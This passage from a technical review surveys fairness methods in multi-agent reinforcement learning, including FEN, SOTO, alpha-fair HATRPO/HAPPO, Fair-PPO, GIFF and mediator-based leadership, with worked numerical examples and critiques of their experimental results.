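Guilt worked best when the group needed volunteers for a shared task, such as cleaning up waste, but only if enough agents had it. In groups of five guilty agents, two did a lot of cleaning, and the group's total return was high. Envy worked best when agents could overuse a common resource, and a few envious agents were enough because they punished overuse.

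When applied to single steps, however, the formula can require an implausible amount of guilt before an agent gives way. At the shared machine, A's adjusted reward is 4 − 4g if it takes a step and −e if it leaves the step to B. A therefore leaves the step to B only if g is above 1 + e/4, so the guilt penalty for being ahead must be larger than the reward.

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared average rewards over time instead. In their system, FEN, agent i's average reward so far is uᵢ, the average across agents is ū, and the agent learns to maximise

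(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|),

where c is the largest possible reward per step and ε is a small positive number. The numerator rewards a productive group, and the denominator punishes an agent for being either above or below the average. Agents estimate ū by repeatedly comparing estimates with their neighbours, so they don't need a central controller.

A single policy has difficulty learning both to earn reward and to share, so each FEN agent has several policies. One pursues the agent's own reward, and the others learn varied behaviour. The agent's controller picks one of these policies every few steps. In a test where four agents shared one resource on a grid, agents that learned selfishly ended up with one using the resource about 88% of the time and another getting nothing. FEN produced the most equal use of the methods tested, though total use was slightly lower.

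Jiang and Lu prove that agents with optimal policies for this reward use the resource fully and share it equally, assuming they can divide it over time in any proportion. Without that assumption, FEN can cause levelling down. Suppose again that B has only two steps' worth of work, and the returns are (32, 2). With ε = 0.1 and constant factors omitted, A's FEN reward is 17/(0.1 + 0.88), or about 17.3. If A leaves the machine idle enough to lower its own return to 2, its FEN reward rises to 2/0.1 = 20.

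*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) criticised FEN for assuming equal access to resources and for using a measure of inequality that doesn't guarantee efficiency. Its system, SOTO, maximises a welfare function such as generalized Gini welfare. SOTO also separates the learners from the parties it aims to treat fairly. For example, a traffic light can learn on behalf of the drivers at its intersection, and it may observe only their waiting times.

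Each SOTO learner has two networks. The self-oriented network learns to maximise the returns of the learner's own users. The team-oriented network learns to maximise welfare, and takes as input the action the self-oriented network would choose and the neighbours' estimated returns. Early in training, learners mostly follow the self-oriented network, because they must know how to earn a reward before they can share it. They follow it less and less, and stop halfway through training. If a learner later falls behind its neighbours, its team-oriented network can still copy the self-oriented network's suggestion.

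Zimmer and colleagues prove that learning brings welfare within some distance of the best possible value. The distance depends partly on the error from ignoring how one learner's action affects the others. This error may be large in the problems where coordination matters. The result also assumes a concave objective. Welfare functions are concave in the agents' returns, but returns are generally not concave in a neural network's parameters.

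### One welfare function for the whole team

In more recent work, all the agents share a welfare function as their objective. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses proportional fairness but does not prove that learning converges. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, a June 2026 follow-up by the same group, proves convergence for the whole alpha-fair family.

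The method rests on a fair advantage, which adds up the agents' separate advantages from a joint action after dividing each by

(ν + Vⱼ)^α,

where Vⱼ is agent j's expected return from the start of the run. Apart from the small constant ν, these are the same weights as in the policy gradient for alpha-fairness.

In each round, the agents update their policies one after another in random order. Each chooses the policy that maximizes expected fair advantage minus a penalty for moving far from its current policy, given the changes earlier agents have just made. An agent can always keep its old policy, which scores zero, so welfare never falls from one round to the next.

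Any joint policy that the process settles on is a Nash equilibrium with respect to the team's welfare, meaning that no agent can raise that welfare by changing its policy alone. At the shared machine, (20, 5) is such an equilibrium under proportional fairness, because if A took one more step, the product of the returns would fall from 100 to 96. A selfish A would still take the step, because its own return would rise from 20 to 24.

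Such an equilibrium need not be the best policy for the team either. Suppose both agents earn more when one sets up a machine and the other runs it. If neither is doing its part, neither can raise their returns by acting alone, so the team can remain at the lower returns.

The proof also requires every agent to see the whole state and every update to be very small. With two agents, γ = 0.99, α = 1, ν = 0.1 and advantages of at most 1, the weight on the penalty is nearly 9 million. The practical versions, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, instead limit how far each update can go and estimate the advantages with neural networks, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them. Training often became unstable when α was above 1, because a few agents that learned badly dominated the updates.

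### Penalties and arbitrators

A designer who wants to reduce a gap between groups can add a penalty to each agent's own objective. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Fair-PPO, an algorithm based on PPO. The penalty is a weighted sum of two differences between the groups, one in their average returns in the last run and one in their predicted future returns.

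Both parts of the penalty, as La Malfa and colleagues write it, have a weakness. The gap in returns from the last run is already fixed, so it does not affect a gradient step on the stated objective. The predicted gap comes from the learner's own estimates, so the learner can shrink it by predicting equal returns without producing them.

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* changes how a central arbitrator uses the values that agents learn, without changing how they learn them. Each agent learns how much each action is worth to it in the long run and reports these values to the arbitrator. An ordinary arbitrator would pick the feasible allocation with the highest total value. The framework, GIFF, first adds to each value an estimate of how much the action would improve fairness, given what every agent has received so far.

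Estimating each agent's gain separately can hide the benefit of leaving a job to a poorer agent. Suppose two agents have totals of 10 and 2, a job is worth 1 to either, and the arbitrator measures fairness by the sum of the logarithms of their totals. Giving the job to the richer agent raises this measure by about 0.10, but giving it to the poorer agent would raise it by about 0.41. GIFF therefore adds a correction to the richer agent's score, here the difference of −0.31 multiplied by a weight δ. If the arbitrator considers only fairness, that score becomes negative once δ exceeds about 0.31.

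If the reported values are accurate and no agent loses anything, the welfare gains calculated for each agent alone never add up to more than the true improvement under alpha-fairness, max-min or generalized Gini welfare. For max-min, this guarantee can be uninformative because the separate gains can add up to zero even when welfare improves. If two agents both have 5 and each receives 1, the minimum rises by 1, but neither agent's gain alone would have raised it.

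GIFF doesn't require agents to care about fairness, but it relies on them to report accurately how much a resource is worth to them. An agent that overstates this value may receive more than it should.

### When fairness lowers the total and when it raises it

If learners always found the best policy for their objective, no fair objective could produce a higher total return than maximising that total directly. Fair objectives still produced higher totals in some experiments, so the learners trained to maximise the total must have missed better policies.

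The clearest case is CleanUp, a simulation in which agents pick apples that stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but earn nothing for cleaning it. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents with a shared objective. Agents trained to maximise their total return picked about 40 apples per run, with a Gini index near 0.8, because only two of them learned to harvest. Those trained to maximise proportional fairness picked about 120 and shared them fairly evenly.

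Xu and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. When every agent is rewarded for every apple, an agent's reward carries little information about its own actions, so some agents never learn to do anything useful. Proportional fairness weakens this interference by giving less weight to the gains of agents that already have many apples.

The June follow-up supports this explanation, because the advantage in CleanUp almost disappeared when a stronger learner maximised the total. It compared fair and ordinary versions of HATRPO and HAPPO at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, in runs of 500 steps. In CleanUp, the fair versions picked barely more apples than the ordinary ones, and Xu and colleagues' earlier algorithm seemed to do better than both. In CommonHarvest, where apples grow back only if enough others remain nearby, the fair versions picked slightly more apples and shared them more equally. A higher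 α generally meant a more equal division, except for α-fair HAPPO in CommonHarvest at α = 1.5. At the same setting in CleanUp, α-fair HAPPO's harvest fell sharply during training.

Fairness can also raise the total return when agents would otherwise pursue only their own. Zimmer and colleagues simulated nine intersections, each with its own learning traffic light. Lights that minimised only the waiting time at their own intersection did worse overall than a fixed cycle. A light that sends cars on too quickly can jam the next intersection. SOTO's lights took account of each other, so they had the lowest waiting times of all the methods.

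Sharing lowers the total return when handovers take time. In one of GIFF's tests, four agents compete for a single job over 100 steps, and the agent that holds the job must give up a step before another can take over. One agent working throughout earns 100. If the agents share the job equally and swap as often as they can, half the steps go to waste and the total is 50. If each agent instead has a single block of 25 steps and loses one to the handover, each earns 24 and the total is 96. After a search over its two settings, GIFF found nearly optimal policies with few swaps, without information about when the run would end. Fewer swaps mean longer waits for a turn, so these policies would be less attractive if fairness also had to hold over short periods.

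In another test, an arbitrator assigned households to one of four homelessness-prevention services, based on estimates of each household's risk of becoming homeless again. The test grouped households by each of 38 features in turn and compared the groups' average risk. For about 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the Gini index between groups by 60%. This sometimes required a higher total risk, and the Gini index can fall because the safer groups become less safe.

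La Malfa and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces efficiency, but their hospital simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion. Three learners assign patients to wards, escorts to patients with impaired mobility, and doctors to crowded wards. The patients are affected by these decisions but don't learn. In the table, the gap is the difference in reward between patients with and without impaired mobility.

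| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.8 |
| Fair-PPO, mildest setting shown | 105.7 | 7.0 |
| Fair-PPO, fairest setting shown | 68.7 | 5.3 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.8 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.1 |

The fairest penalty setting narrowed PPO's gap by 22% and treated 35% fewer patients. But in a second comparison, which split patients by medical priority, PPO without any penalty treated only 63.9 patients a day. PPO's results without a penalty therefore varied by more than the drop attributed to the penalty. PPO also sent more than half of all patients to the wrong ward. SOTO treated over twice as many patients as PPO while also aiming at fairness, so PPO was far from the point where fairness must reduce the total number treated.

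Fair-PPO's results were better in Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which two groups of agents prefer berries of different colours and half of each group can move only every second turn. Several settings narrowed the gap between slow and fast agents but somewhat reduced total reward. Under the fairest policies, agents spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps others; under the least fair, they ate more. FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate the berries until few were left. Grupen and colleagues noticed the same problem among their pursuers, whose fairness score improved when they all began to fail.

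### Keeping selfish agents fair

In all these systems, the designer can build fairness into the agents or the arbitrator. When agents have their own interests, a fair policy lasts only if each agent does at least as well by following it as by deviating from it.

Xu and colleagues calculate how much an agent must care about others for cooperation to be stable. In their model, agent i maximises

log Rᵢ + a · Σ log Rⱼ,

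where the sum runs over the other agents' payoffs and a is the level of altruism. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator 1. Cooperation is stable if a is at least log(4/3)/log(3/1), or about 0.26. With plain payoffs in place of logarithms, the threshold would be 0.5.

In this game, mutual defection also remains stable at every level of altruism up to 1, so two fairly altruistic players may still end up there. The threshold can be much higher in other games. At the shared machine, if A could take steps from B at will, moving a little time from B to A, starting at (20, 5), would raise A's logarithm as much as it lowered B's. A would therefore leave the division alone only at a = 1, where it cares about B's logarithm as much as its own.

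In CleanUp, partial altruism worked better than full altruism. Agents trained with a = 0.7 picked the most apples, while those with a = 1 picked the fewest and shared them least equally, probably because of the same credit assignment problem. The harvest was also lower at a = 0.2, because the agents cleaned less. This approach relies on a designer making the agents altruistic, so it doesn't help when they belong to competing owners.

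*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead leaves the agents selfish and changes their incentives. At each step, one agent leads and the others respond with whatever is best for them at that moment. A mediator, which also learns, chooses the leader and tries to maximise the lowest return among the agents. It tracks what each agent has earned and can reward fair leaders by letting them lead again.

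In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who cooperates earns 2 and the follower earns 1, while a leader who defects earns 3 and the follower loses 2. Over four steps, two agents who take turns leading earn 6 each if they always cooperate and 2 each if they always defect. A leader who defects earns 1 more on that step but can lose later turns as leader.

The threat of losing the lead doesn't work in the last step, because there are no later turns to lose. The mediator can therefore also move rewards between the agents at the end of a run. Taking more than 1 from a final leader who defects makes defection unprofitable. The threat also fails when the other agent leads for the last time, because that agent has no later turn as leader to lose. Only a transfer that also takes behaviour before the last step into account could deter it from defecting.

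In experiments with two and four agents, the mediator reached the highest possible minimum return in a version of the game of chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. A fixed leader, alternating leaders and voting all did worse. A mediator without the final transfer came closest to matching the full method, but agents sometimes defected at the end. In another test, two agents collected resources worth either 5 to the leader and 1 to the follower, or 4 to each. When both agents had a selfish option, only the full method consistently led them to choose the resource worth 4 to each.

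These games can't show whether fairness lowers the total return, because the fair choice in each also gives the higher total. For example, cooperation yields 3 per step, compared with 1 for defection, and the equal resource yields 8, compared with 6.

Unlike the result for α-fair HATRPO, this convergence proof concerns selfish agents. It shows that they reach an equilibrium in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy, and the returns are as fair as possible. The proof assumes that everyone knows how the environment works, that leading is always an advantage, and that in each state exactly one action gives a leader the best chance of leading again. The agents must also accept a mediator that can choose leaders and take away rewards.
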